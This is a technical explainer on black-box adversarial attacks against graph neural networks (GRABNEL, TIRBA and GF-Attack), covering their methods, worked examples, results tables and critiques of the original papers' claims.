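GRABNEL is an evasion attack on graph classification, introduced by Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*. Each query must return the victim model's probability for every class, whereas ReWatt needs only the predicted label. From these probabilities GRABNEL computes an attack loss,

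$$\mathcal L(G') = \max_{t\ne y}\log f(G')_t - \log f(G')_y,$$

where $f(G')_t$ is the probability of class $t$ for the altered graph $G'$ and $y$ is the correct class. The loss is positive once another class overtakes the correct one. If the correct class has a probability of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, the loss is −0.69. A flip that changes these to 0.5 and 0.4 raises it to −0.22. The label has not changed, but the attacker can tell that the flip helped.

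GRABNEL searches for a high loss using Bayesian optimisation, a method for functions that are impractical to evaluate many times. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to decide what to try next.

GRABNEL represents each graph as a list of numbers for its model, using the Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure. This gives every node a new label that combines its old label with those of its neighbours, then counts how many nodes have each label. Suppose the accounts in the path 1–2–3–4 all start with the same label. After one round, the two end accounts share one label because each has one neighbour, and the two middle accounts share another because each has two. The counts for one, two and three neighbours are (2, 2, 0), and adding edge 1–3 changes them to (1, 2, 1). Wan and colleagues found that one round was generally enough. With identical starting labels, however,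 one round only counts how many nodes have each number of neighbours, so the model cannot distinguish two flips that produce the same counts. For numerical features, the procedure averages each node's value with the mean of its neighbours' values.

GRABNEL then fits a linear regression that predicts the loss from these numbers $\phi(G')$:

$$\mathcal L(G') \approx \alpha^\top \phi(G') + \varepsilon,\qquad \alpha_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\,1/\lambda_i),$$

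where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Each coefficient $\alpha_i$ has its own $\lambda_i$, which the fit also estimates, and a large $\lambda_i$ holds the coefficient close to zero. The regression can therefore ignore most of the features, which matters when there are many more features than answers. It is a surrogate model, but a narrow one: it predicts only how the loss changes around one graph, and fitting it takes no training labels.

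The regression gives each prediction an uncertainty. GRABNEL uses both to compute a candidate's expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would exceed the highest loss so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the highest loss so far is −0.25. One candidate has a predicted loss of −0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Their expected improvements are about 0.004 and 0.059, so GRABNEL ranks the second higher despite its worse prediction, because its greater uncertainty gives it a better chance of a large gain.

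A genetic algorithm generates candidates by taking the most successful flips so far and moving one end of each to another node, on the assumption that if flipping $(u,v)$ helped, flipping $(u,s)$ may help too. This search uses only the regression to evaluate candidates, so it requires no queries. GRABNEL then queries the victim model on the most promising candidates and refits the regression with the results.

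Searching for several flips at once would be much harder. A graph of 39 nodes has 741 possible single flips but about 274,000 pairs of flips. GRABNEL therefore divides its queries into stages and looks for one flip per stage. If a stage ends without success, GRABNEL keeps the flip that gave the highest loss and continues from there. A later stage can reverse an earlier flip. The attack stops when the predicted label is wrong or the queries run out.

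The same routine works for other kinds of change because only the list of candidates differs. Edge flips already include deletions. For rewiring, the candidates are triples of nodes, as in ReWatt, and for node injection they are new nodes with their features and edges.

### How well GRABNEL works

Wan and colleagues tested GRABNEL on IMDB-MULTI, PROTEINS and COLLAB. PROTEINS has 1,113 graphs with an average of 39 nodes and 73 edges, and COLLAB has 5,000 graphs with an average of 75 nodes and 2,458 edges. The victim models were a GCN and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' values without scaling them by degree. For a graph of $n$ nodes, the attacker could make up to $0.03n^2$ flips, with 40 queries per flip and a cap of 20,000.

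The table gives the victim models' accuracy after each attack. The genetic attack is an earlier method from Dai and colleagues, and the gradient attack is white-box.

| Attack | IMDB-MULTI, GCN | PROTEINS, GCN | COLLAB, GCN | IMDB-MULTI, GIN | PROTEINS, GIN | COLLAB, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 71.7% | 79.7% | 48.9% | 70.5% | 80.8% |
| Random flips | 47.4% | 19.5% | 67.0% | 40.4% | 23.2% | 73.0% |
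| Genetic | 47.8% | 14.9% | 58.6% | 39.7% | 15.5% | 72.3% |
| Gradient | 39.3% | 50.6% | 36.7% | 37.6% | 11.9% | 54.0% |
| GRABNEL | 45.2% | 10.8% | 35.4% | 38.2% | 10.7% | 57.3% |

GRABNEL did better than the random and genetic attacks in every column, and better than the gradient attack in three of the six. The attacks targeted only graphs that the model had classified correctly. Against the GCN, GRABNEL succeeded on about 10% of these graphs in IMDB-MULTI, 85% in PROTEINS and 56% in COLLAB.

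The PROTEINS result is less impressive than it looks, because the budget allows about 45 flips on an average-sized graph with only 73 edges, and random flips also succeeded on 73% of graphs. In a stricter and more informative test, with a budget of $0.001n^2$ (one flip for an average graph), GRABNEL still lowered the GCN's accuracy to 52.6%.

The stages account for much of GRABNEL's success. Wan and colleagues ran a version that kept the stages but chose candidates at random. With the full budget on PROTEINS, it lowered the GCN's accuracy to 10.1%, slightly below GRABNEL's 10.8%. The regression helped more when the task was harder. The random version lowered accuracy only to 60.5% with the one-flip budget, and to 49.8% on COLLAB, compared with 35.4% for GRABNEL on COLLAB.

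On REDDIT-MULTI-5K, with a budget of 3% of the edges, GRABNEL reduced a GCN's accuracy from 45.2% to 23.7%. It turned 21.5% of all test graphs from right to wrong, which is a success rate of about 47% on the graphs the model had classified correctly. ReWatt's success rate on the same dataset was 27%, but this is a share of all test graphs, including those the model already got wrong. Each study also trained its own victim models, so it is unclear which attack is stronger.

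GRABNEL performed nearly as well when restricted to ReWatt's kind of rewiring. On PROTEINS, it did almost as well when new edges could only join nodes two steps apart, and its success rate fell slightly when it also had to rewire edges instead of flipping them.

If a graph's edges have weights, an attacker can change the weights without adding or deleting edges. Wan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, each converted into a graph of about 75 patches, with the distances between patches as edge weights. GRABNEL swapped the weights of two edges that shared a node. The victim model classified about 95% of the unaltered images correctly, and GRABNEL eventually fooled it on all of those, with an average of 1.84 swaps per image. The random version with stages needed an average of 2.54.

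The last experiment used node injection against a GCN that labels rumours on Twitter as true, false or mixed. Each graph represents a discussion, with accounts as nodes and replies and retweets as edges. The attacker could not alter existing accounts but could add new ones, up to 5% of the number already there. Each new account could have no more connections than the average account. To resemble a newly opened account, it was given the lowest age and follower count in the discussion. GRABNEL reduced the detector's effectiveness by about a third. Random injection also did fairly well, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the small size of most discussions.

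### Where the successful changes lie

Wan and colleagues examined examples of successful attacks and found that the altered edges tended to cluster, often sharing a node or lying a few steps apart. This probably explains why the two-step limit made so little difference.

Many changes also affected the graph's communities, which are groups of densely connected nodes. In IMDB-MULTI, attacks on the GCN tended to merge communities or delete edges inside them, whereas attacks on the GIN added edges within communities and deleted edges between them. A defender who watched only for communities breaking up would therefore miss many attacks on a GIN.

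Nodes with few edges were often the most vulnerable. In the Twitter graphs, the injected accounts almost never replied to the original tweet and instead connected to accounts on the periphery of the discussion. ReWatt, by contrast, concentrated on the node with the most edges in two Reddit graphs. Both findings come from selected examples, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

### How TIRBA builds a node

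TIRBA is an evasion attack on node classification. It adds one node to the graph to make the victim model mislabel a chosen target. Lan and Yuan introduced it in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*. It builds on G²A2C, an attack from *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022).

Both attacks use actor-critic reinforcement learning, which trains two networks together. The actor chooses the changes, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current graph. When a change earns more than the critic's estimate, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. The reward for a change is

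$$r_t = \mathcal L(G'_{t+1}) - \mathcal L(G'_t),$$

where $\mathcal L$ rises as the victim model becomes less confident in the label it first gave the target. Like GRABNEL, both attacks therefore need the model's class probabilities.

G²A2C generates the new node's features first and then uses a separate network to choose its edges. Lan and Yuan argue that this coordinates the two choices poorly. TIRBA also has one network for features and one for edges, but they exchange their intermediate results and both receive information about the target. The attack then proceeds as follows:

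1. It finds the class that the victim model considers second most likely for the target, and averages the features of nodes in that class to get a vector $C$.
2. It adds this average to the feature network's own scores $z$, giving $z_g = z + \alpha C$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. With some random noise added, a sigmoid function turns these scores into features between 0 and 1.
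3. It connects the new node to the target.
4. If the budget allows more edges, it scores the other nodes as possible neighbours, using the features it has just generated.

The new node therefore resembles members of the class that the model could most easily be made to assign to the target. If a paper is on one subject but the model gives another subject a substantial probability, TIRBA would add a fake paper typical of the second subject that cites the real paper.

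### How well TIRBA works

In the main experiments, the attack could add one node with one edge. The table shows misclassification rates for a GCN. Cora-ML is another citation network, and PGD is a gradient-based attack.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random node | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| PGD | 48.0% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
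| G²A2C | 33.1% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

Lan and Yuan tested four kinds of victim model on each dataset, and TIRBA had the highest rate in all 16 cases, by 4 to 26 percentage points. Its best result was 94.0%, against a GAT on Pubmed.

These results don't test whether TIRBA chooses features and edges well together. With a budget of one edge, the new node must connect to the target, so the fourth step never happens and the attack only has to choose features. This fits with the finding that removing the class average weakened TIRBA more than removing any other component. With larger edge budgets, however, the misclassification rate on Cora and Pubmed rose before levelling off.

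The class average also gives TIRBA information that G²A2C does not use. To compute it, the attacker must know which nodes belong to the second class. Lan and Yuan do not specify whether the attacker learns this from known labels or from the victim model's predictions, which might take extra queries.

Adding a random node nearly tripled the error rate on Pubmed but barely changed it on Cora, which is a reason for caution about the Pubmed results. One possible reason for the increase is that the random nodes had much larger feature values than real documents, which can happen because Pubmed's features are continuous.

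### Queries per success

Lan and Yuan describe the attacker's queries as limited, but they set no numerical limit and do not report how many TIRBA used. Ju and colleagues report no count for G²A2C either. Both attacks query the victim model throughout training, so the total could be large. We cannot tell from these results whether TIRBA uses fewer queries than GRABNEL, and the two attack different tasks anyway.

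GRABNEL's budget allows about 1,800 queries for a PROTEINS graph of average size, and 85% of its attacks succeeded, so it used at most roughly 2,100 queries per success, counting those from failed attacks. The true figure should be well below this because successful attacks stop early.

An attacker who sees only labels can succeed with a similar number of queries. The attack by Mu and colleagues first finds any set of flips that changes the label, then uses more queries to look for a smaller set. On COIL, a dataset of graphs made from images, it averaged 1,621 queries per graph and succeeded on 91.5% of them, or about 1,770 queries per success. The datasets and edge budgets differ, so this doesn't show that labels are as useful as probabilities.

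Wan and colleagues compared GRABNEL with RL-S2V on random graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, allowing one flip. GRABNEL did better with up to 100 queries per graph, and RL-S2V needed orders of magnitude more queries in total. But graphs this small have only 105 to 190 possible flips, so 100 queries can cover more than half of them. Random search with up to 400 queries also performed strongly. In the original RL-S2V study, the random attack had only one try per graph, which made RL-S2V look better.

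The gap was much smaller in another comparison. Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, developed an attack that keeps a score for each possible flip and updates the scores after every query. With 50 queries per target, its success rates on citation networks were above 80%. RL-S2V needed only 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for similar success. The gap is probably smaller because this count seems to leave out RL-S2V's training queries, which Wan and colleagues included.

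GRABNEL needs fewer queries than ReWatt for a handful of threads, but an attacker with thousands of targets could save queries by training a ReWatt policy first. At 40 queries per flip and a budget of 3% of the edges, GRABNEL would need at most about 520 queries for an average thread in REDDIT-MULTI-12K. One pass through ReWatt's training graphs takes about 13,000 queries, enough for about 25 such attacks, and training may take many passes. Once trained, ReWatt needs at most 13 queries for a thread of that size.

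## How GF-Attack works without labels or predictions

GF-Attack makes no queries. Chang, Rong and colleagues designed it for restricted black-box access, the most limited of the three access levels they distinguish in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (2019). It attacks node classification by flipping edges at a chosen target node.

An attacker without labels or predictions has no obvious quantity to maximise. ReWatt gets a reward when the predicted label changes, GRABNEL uses the class probabilities, and Nettack trains a surrogate model on known labels. Chang and colleagues therefore needed a measure of damage that depends only on the adjacency matrix $A$ and the feature matrix $X$. They chose to attack the embeddings, the rows of numbers that a model computes for the nodes and a classifier then uses to predict the labels.

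The longer journal version, *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021), keeps the method, adds a theorem for attackers who do not know how many layers the victim model has, and repeats the experiments under clearer conditions.

### The model as a graph filter

Chang and colleagues describe a GNN as two steps:

$$\tilde X = h(S)\,X,\qquad Z = \sigma(\tilde X\,\Theta).$$

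The matrix $S$ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal and between neighbours, so it mixes features as $\hat A$ does in a GCN. The graph filter $h(S)$ is a polynomial in $S$, such as $S^2$ for two rounds of mixing. The second step applies the learned weights $\Theta$ and a function $\sigma$ to give the embeddings $Z$.

The attacker can compute the whole first step. In an evasion attack $\Theta$ stays fixed, so the attacker can harm the embeddings only by changing the filter.

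For an SGC with $K$ layers, Chang and colleagues use the filter

$$h(S) = (B+I)^K,\qquad B = D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}.$$

GF-Attack uses the same filter for a GCN as for simplified graph convolution (SGC). This is only an approximation, because a GCN has a ReLU between its layers. The justification is Wu and colleagues' finding that the two models filter features in a similar way.

The formula also adds the self-loops after scaling by degree, whereas Kipf and Welling's GCN adds them before. For the three-account path 1–2–3, $B+I$ has eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0, while the GCN's filter has eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/6. The learned weights can absorb a factor of two, and halving the first set gives 1, 1/2 and 0, so only the last eigenvalue differs.

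### Measuring the damage

A symmetric filter splits into $n$ parts, one for each node in the graph:

$$h(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^\top,\qquad \lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n.$$

Each eigenvector $u_i$ is a pattern of values over the nodes. The product $u_i^\top X$ measures how strongly the features follow that pattern, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which the filter multiplies it. The factor is large when neighbours have similar values in the pattern and near zero when they have opposite values. In the three-account example, a two-layer filter multiplies the path's three patterns by 4, 1 and 0.

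A rank-$T$ approximation keeps the $T$ parts with the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the embeddings of trained models can have very low rank, which means that a few patterns account for nearly all of their content. They reason that good embeddings lose little in such an approximation, so an attacker should make the loss as large as possible:

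$$\mathcal L = \big\|h(S')X - h(S')_T X\big\|_F^2 = \Big\|\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\lambda'_i\,u_iu_i^\top X\Big\|_F^2.$$

Primed symbols refer to the altered graph, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Raising $\mathcal L$ makes the filter pass more of what it would normally suppress.

Chang and colleagues consider this error hard to maximise directly and maximise an upper bound instead:

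$$\mathcal L \;\le\; \sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\lambda_i'^{\,2}\;\cdot\;\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\|u_i^\top X\|^2.$$

For a GCN or SGC with $K$ layers, this becomes

$$\max_{A'}\;\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}(\lambda'_i+1)^{2K}\;\cdot\;\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\|u_i^\top X\|^2,$$

where $\lambda'_i$ now stands for the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of $B$ after the attack.

The bound throws away useful information for no clear gain. Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular to one another, so the error is exactly

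$$\mathcal L = \sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\lambda_i'^{\,2}\,\|u_i^\top X\|^2,$$

which takes no more effort to compute. In the exact version, each eigenvalue counts in proportion to how strongly the features follow its pattern. The bound adds up the eigenvalues and the feature strengths separately, so it no longer matters which eigenvalue belongs to which pattern.

This can change which flip looks best. Suppose the approximation drops two patterns, which the features follow with strengths 10 and 1. One flip would make the squared eigenvalues 1 and 0, and another would make them 0 and 2. The exact errors are 10 and 2, so the first flip does more damage, but the bounds are 11 and 22, so the second looks more damaging. The journal version states a theorem that the error and the bound always rise together when the dropped eigenvalues have the same sign. Its proof shows only that each rises when a single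 eigenvalue grows in size, and the example shows that they can still rank two flips differently.

### DeepWalk and LINE

Chang and colleagues also apply the method to two older ways of computing embeddings that ignore node features. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph, treats each walk like a sentence, and trains a language model to give similar embeddings to nodes that appear within a window of $K$ steps. LINE uses only direct neighbours. Neither method needs labels, and a separate classifier learns to predict labels from the finished embeddings.

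An earlier proof by Qiu and colleagues made it possible to treat these methods as filters. It showed that DeepWalk implicitly factorises the matrix

$$M = \log\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)}{bK}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}(D^{-1}A)^k\Big)D^{-1}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is the total degree and $b$ is the number of random nodes that training contrasts with each real pair. The matrix $D^{-1}A$ holds the probabilities of a single step of a random walk, and its $k$-th power holds those of $k$ steps. The sum is therefore a polynomial in a matrix that mixes neighbours, which is what the filter description requires. LINE is the case $K=1$.

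The attack loss for DeepWalk is

$$\max_{A'}\;\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{d_{\min}}\Big|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_i'^{\,k}\Big|\right)^{2}\cdot\;\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\|u_i^\top X\|^2,$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree in the graph. It has the same structure as the loss for GCNs, with an average over walks of different lengths in place of the power $2K$. The formula still contains the features $X$, although DeepWalk and LINE never use them.

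### Estimating the new eigenvalues

Computing all the eigenvalues afresh for every possible flip would be very slow. Chang and colleagues compute them once, for the original graph, and then estimate how each flip would change them. If $u_i$ solves $Au_i=\lambda_iDu_i$, and the flip changes $A$ by $\Delta A$ and $D$ by $\Delta D$, then

$$\lambda'_i \approx \lambda_i + \frac{u_i^\top\Delta A\,u_i-\lambda_i\,u_i^\top\Delta D\,u_i}{u_i^\top D\,u_i}.$$

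These $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $B$ with each entry divided by the square root of the node's degree. The formula is first-order, like the estimate Ma and colleagues used for rewiring, but it has an extra term because a flip also changes the degrees, and $B$ depends on them.

The calculation for one flip is short. If we scale $u_i$ so that the denominator is 1, adding an edge between nodes $v$ and $t$ changes the eigenvalue by about

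$$2u_vu_t-\lambda_i(u_v^2+u_t^2),$$

and deleting an edge changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. Only the two entries of the eigenvector at the ends of the edge matter.

The path 1–2–3 shows how far off the estimate can be. Its three patterns are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,0,-1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$. Suppose the attacker adds edge 1–3, which turns the path into a triangle. For the pattern $(1,0,-1)$, which has eigenvalue 0, the numerator is $2\cdot1\cdot(-1)-0=-2$ and the denominator is $1+0+1=2$, so the estimated change is −1.

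| Pattern on the path | Eigenvalue before | Estimate after adding 1–3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,0,-1)$ | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| $(1,-1,1)$ | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |

The two lower estimates swap places. In order of size, the estimated eigenvalues are still 1, 0 and −1, so the attack would treat the new edge as having no effect. The true eigenvalues after the flip are 1, −1/2 and −1/2.

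The true effect on the loss depends on $T$, which the attacker chooses. For a two-layer model, the eigenvalue part of the loss is the sum of $(\lambda'_i+1)^4$ over the dropped patterns. If $T=2$, the approximation drops only the lowest eigenvalue, and the new edge raises the sum from 0 to 1/16, which counts as damage. If $T=1$, it drops the lowest two, and the same edge lowers the sum from 1 to 1/8, so it does not count as damage.

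The estimate is much better when one edge is a tiny part of a large graph. Let $s = u^\top\Delta D\,u\,/\,u^\top D\,u$ be the added degree relative to the total, with each node weighted by its squared entry in the pattern. If adding the edge leaves the pattern itself unchanged, a short calculation gives

$$\text{true change} = \frac{\text{estimated change}}{1+s}.$$

For $(1,0,-1)$ on the path, $s=1$, so the estimate is twice the true change. Cora has 5,069 edges by one count. In a graph with that many edges, a pattern with entries of equal size at every node has $s\approx0.0002$, so the error is about 0.02% of the change. A new edge usually alters the patterns too. The formula leaves this out, but the effect also tends to be small in a large graph.

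Even in a graph with thousands of edges, however, one new edge can be a large change for a pattern that has nearly all its weight on a few nodes with few edges. For example, a document with one citation doubles its degree when it gains a second. Citation networks contain many documents with few citations, and the estimates are probably least reliable around them.

### Choosing the edge

For a target node $t$ and a budget of $\beta$ edge flips, the attack proceeds as follows:

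1. It computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $B$ for the original graph.
2. It lists every pair $(v,t)$ in which $v$ is another node.
3. For each pair, it estimates the new eigenvalues and computes the loss.
4. It makes the $\beta$ flips with the highest losses.

In a graph of 2,500 nodes, considering only edges at the target leaves only 2,499 pairs to score. With 128 eigenvalues per pair, that makes about 320,000 small calculations. Chang and colleagues support this restriction by citing earlier experiments in which edges at the target did far more damage than edges elsewhere.

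The attack scores every flip on the original graph and doesn't update the scores after each flip. When it can change several edges, it may therefore choose flips that work well separately but overlap in their effects. GRABNEL avoids this by continuing from the altered graph after each stage.

The loss measures damage to the embeddings of the whole graph, and the target node $t$ only determines which edge flips the attack considers. GF-Attack looks for the flip at $t$ that does the most overall damage, on the assumption that this will also disrupt the prediction for $t$. Unlike TIRBA, which uses class averages, it cannot push $t$ towards a particular wrong class.

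### Whether the features matter

Chang and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for using only the structure of the graph, but the formula in the journal version does not support their claim that using features is an advantage. Its second factor, $\sum_{i>T}\|u_i^\top X\|^2$, uses the eigenvectors of the original graph, so it is the same for every candidate flip. It multiplies every score by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. An attacker who replaced the words in every document with random ones would normally choose the same edge.

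The conference version writes this factor with the eigenvectors of the altered graph, which would change with each flip. But its algorithm updates only the eigenvalues, and recomputing the eigenvectors for each flip would undo the time saved by the estimate. The implementation of GF-Attack in GraphWar, an independent library of graph attacks, also seems to keep the eigenvectors fixed, since its scoring function takes one set of eigenvectors for all candidate edges.

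Features could still have a slight influence in practice. If a flip changes the order of the estimated eigenvalues, as it did on the path, a program might drop a different set of patterns for that flip and so compute a different feature factor. This side effect of sorting would matter only when eigenvalues near the cut-off change places. The exact error would depend on the features more directly, because it weights each eigenvalue by its own feature strength even when the eigenvectors stay fixed.

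If the ranking ignores features, GF-Attack would need only the graph's edges, which is even less information than claimed. It would also be unable to pick out documents whose words differ from the target's, although a false citation to such a document should mislead a GCN more.

### Unknown depth and the choice of $T$

The loss for a GCN depends on the number of layers, $K$, which an attacker with restricted black-box access would not normally know. The journal version addresses this with a theorem. If $T$ is large enough that every dropped eigenvalue of $B$ is negative, the loss for a large $K$ is a lower bound on the loss for every smaller $K$. This is because all eigenvalues of $B$ lie between −1 and 1, so each $\lambda'_i+1$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and $(\lambda'_i+1)^{2K}$ shrinks or stays at zero as $K$ grows. An eigenvalue of −0.5, for example, contributes 0.25 for one layer,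 0.0625 for two and about 0.001 for five.

Chang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the depth can choose a fairly large $K$ and still attack shallower models effectively. The theorem guarantees that the loss for a shallower model is at least as high as the value the attacker reaches. But this bound can be very low, and the best flip for a deep model may not be the best for a shallow one. Suppose one flip makes the dropped eigenvalues −0.1 and −0.9, and another makes both −0.3. With one layer, the sums are 0.82 and 0.98, so the second flip is better. With two layers, they are 0.66 and 0.48, so the first is better.

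The condition on $T$ matters because, if $\lambda'_i$ is positive, $(\lambda'_i+1)^{2K}$ grows with $K$ instead of shrinking, and the loss for a deep model may no longer be a lower bound. In both papers, Chang and colleagues drop the 128 smallest eigenvalues. Cora has more than 2,000 eigenvalues, so the dropped ones are very probably all negative. But the approximation then keeps over 90% of the patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the original idea that a few patterns contain nearly everything.

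It is also unclear which eigenvalues the experiments used. In the notes to their code, Chang and colleagues describe the basic setting as the 128 smallest eigenvalues, but write that the published results came from the 128 "largest" and from the largest half. GraphWar's documentation also refers to the largest eigenvalues and recommends half the number of nodes to reproduce the Cora results. If the attack used the largest eigenvalues, many of them would be positive and the theorem would not apply. The choice also affects the size of the sum considerably, since with two layers an eigenvalue of −0.9 adds 0.0001 and an eigenvalue of 0.5 adds about 5.

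For DeepWalk, the corresponding theorem requires the attacker's $K$ to satisfy

$$K \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-T}{\min f(K)}}\;\frac{1}{1+\lambda'_{\min}},$$

where $f(K)$ is the part of the loss that depends on the window size and $\lambda'_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue other than −1. The square root is never below 1, so $K$ must be at least $1/(1+\lambda'_{\min})$. If the smallest eigenvalue is −0.9, for instance, $K$ must be at least 10. The experiments went up to $K=5$, which can satisfy the condition only if no eigenvalue lies between −1 and −0.8. That is unlikely in a large, sparse graph.

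Chang and colleagues tested different depths on Citeseer, using GCNs and SGCs with two to five layers and DeepWalk with windows of one to five steps. The attack lowered accuracy on every model at every value of $K$ they tried, and $K=5$ usually lowered it most. This is good evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the model's exact depth. They see the results as confirming the theorem, but a lower bound does not predict that the largest $K$ will work best.

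They also report that attacks on SGC worked better than attacks on GCN and suggest that the ReLUs make a GCN more robust. The one-edge results on Citeseer point to a simpler explanation, which is that SGC was less accurate before the attack. With two layers, SGC started 2.8 points below GCN and lost less accuracy, ending at 63.5% compared with GCN's 64.7%.

### The other attacks in the comparison

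Chang and colleagues compared GF-Attack with RL-S2V, random flips, a rule that picks edges by the degrees of their endpoints, and $\mathcal A_{class}$, which Bojchevski and Günnemann introduced in 2019 as an attack on DeepWalk. Like GF-Attack, $\mathcal A_{class}$ estimates the effect of a flip from the eigenvalues of the original graph, but it aims to raise DeepWalk's training loss and uses only the adjacency matrix. Chang and colleagues criticise it for ignoring features.

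Some of these attackers may have more than restricted black-box access. RL-S2V learns from the victim model's predictions. $\mathcal A_{class}$ uses a logistic regression to classify nodes from their embeddings, and training it requires labels. If the attacker trains it, $\mathcal A_{class}$ has information that GF-Attack lacks. Either advantage would make GF-Attack's lead more impressive.

The random and degree-based attacks may instead have been at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues describe them as choosing edges in the graph, but don't say that the edges had to touch the target. GF-Attack always changes an edge at the target, which is a strong choice even without its scoring. A fairer test of the scoring would compare it with flipping a random edge at the same node.

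### Results with one edge

The experiments used the largest connected component of each citation network. The victim models trained on 10% of the nodes, with another 10% for validation, and the attacker could flip one edge per target.

Each target gets its own altered copy of the graph, so accuracy cannot be measured on a single graph. Chang and colleagues follow Dai and colleagues in measuring it as the share of targets labelled correctly. The victim model labels each target on that target's copy. A fall of 7.6 points therefore means that 76 more targets in every 1,000 received a wrong label, each after a different flip, not that one false citation lowered accuracy that much across the whole network. Under poisoning, this measure requires training a new model for each altered copy.

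The conference version gives the following falls in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Random | Degree | RL-S2V | $\mathcal A_{class}$ | GF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 80.20% | 1.90 | 2.21 | 5.20 | 3.62 | 7.60 |
| Cora, SGC | 78.82% | 1.22 | 4.42 | 5.62 | 2.96 | 9.73 |
| Cora, DeepWalk | 77.23% | 1.76 | 3.08 | 5.24 | 6.29 | 5.31 |
| Cora, LINE | 76.75% | 1.84 | 12.40 | 10.38 | 7.55 | 13.27 |
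| Citeseer, GCN | 72.50% | 2.86 | 4.68 | 6.50 | 3.48 | 7.78 |
| Citeseer, SGC | 69.68% | 1.47 | 5.21 | 4.08 | 2.83 | 6.19 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 69.68% | 6.62 | 9.67 | 12.13 | 12.56 | 12.50 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 65.15% | 1.78 | 12.55 | 20.10 | 10.28 | 22.11 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 80.40% | 1.75 | 3.86 | 6.40 | 4.21 | 7.96 |
| Pubmed, SGC | 80.21% | 1.77 | 4.44 | 6.11 | 2.25 | 7.20 |
| Pubmed, DeepWalk | 78.69% | 1.25 | 2.43 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 7.43 |
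| Pubmed, LINE | 72.12% | 1.01 | 13.05 | 13.21 | 6.75 | 14.16 |

GF-Attack did the most damage in 10 of the 12 cases. The exceptions were DeepWalk on Cora and Citeseer, where $\mathcal A_{class}$, the attack designed for DeepWalk, did more. LINE was the most vulnerable model on every dataset, perhaps because DeepWalk's random walks blur the effect of a single edge. But choosing edges by degree did almost as much damage to LINE on Cora and Pubmed, so the eigenvalues added little there.

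The journal version separates poisoning from evasion and adds ChebyNet, a GNN that learns its filter coefficients in training, as a victim model. It also uses the GCN loss against every victim model, so the attacker no longer needs to know which kind of model it faces. The table compares GF-Attack with the best of the other four attacks in each case, again in percentage points. DeepWalk and LINE have no evasion results because they must train again to embed an altered graph.

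| Dataset and model | Best other attack, poisoning | GF-Attack, poisoning | Best other attack, evasion | GF-Attack, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 4.10 | 5.56 | 3.25 | 4.76 |
| Cora, SGC | 6.54 | 7.09 | 4.59 | 5.23 |
| Cora, ChebyNet | 8.10 | 9.10 | 4.18 | 4.54 |
| Cora, DeepWalk | 8.63 | 9.95 | – | – |
| Cora, LINE | 7.12 | 9.74 | – | – |
| Citeseer, GCN | 5.42 | 8.47 | 2.71 | 4.14 |
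| Citeseer, SGC | 6.14 | 9.04 | 3.80 | 5.33 |
| Citeseer, ChebyNet | 5.96 | 8.06 | 3.67 | 4.96 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 13.24 | 12.38 | – | – |
| Citeseer, LINE | 10.05 | 10.91 | – | – |
| Pubmed, GCN | 5.64 | 7.06 | – | – |
| Pubmed, SGC | 6.71 | 7.20 | – | – |
| Pubmed, ChebyNet | 5.92 | 7.64 | – | – |
| Pubmed, DeepWalk | 5.10 | 7.14 | – | – |
| Pubmed, LINE | 12.21 | 13.26 | – | – |

GF-Attack was the most effective attack in 14 of the 15 poisoning tests and in all six evasion tests. Poisoning did more damage than evasion throughout, although the theory assumes evasion. On Cora, ChebyNet's accuracy fell twice as much when the model trained on the altered graph.

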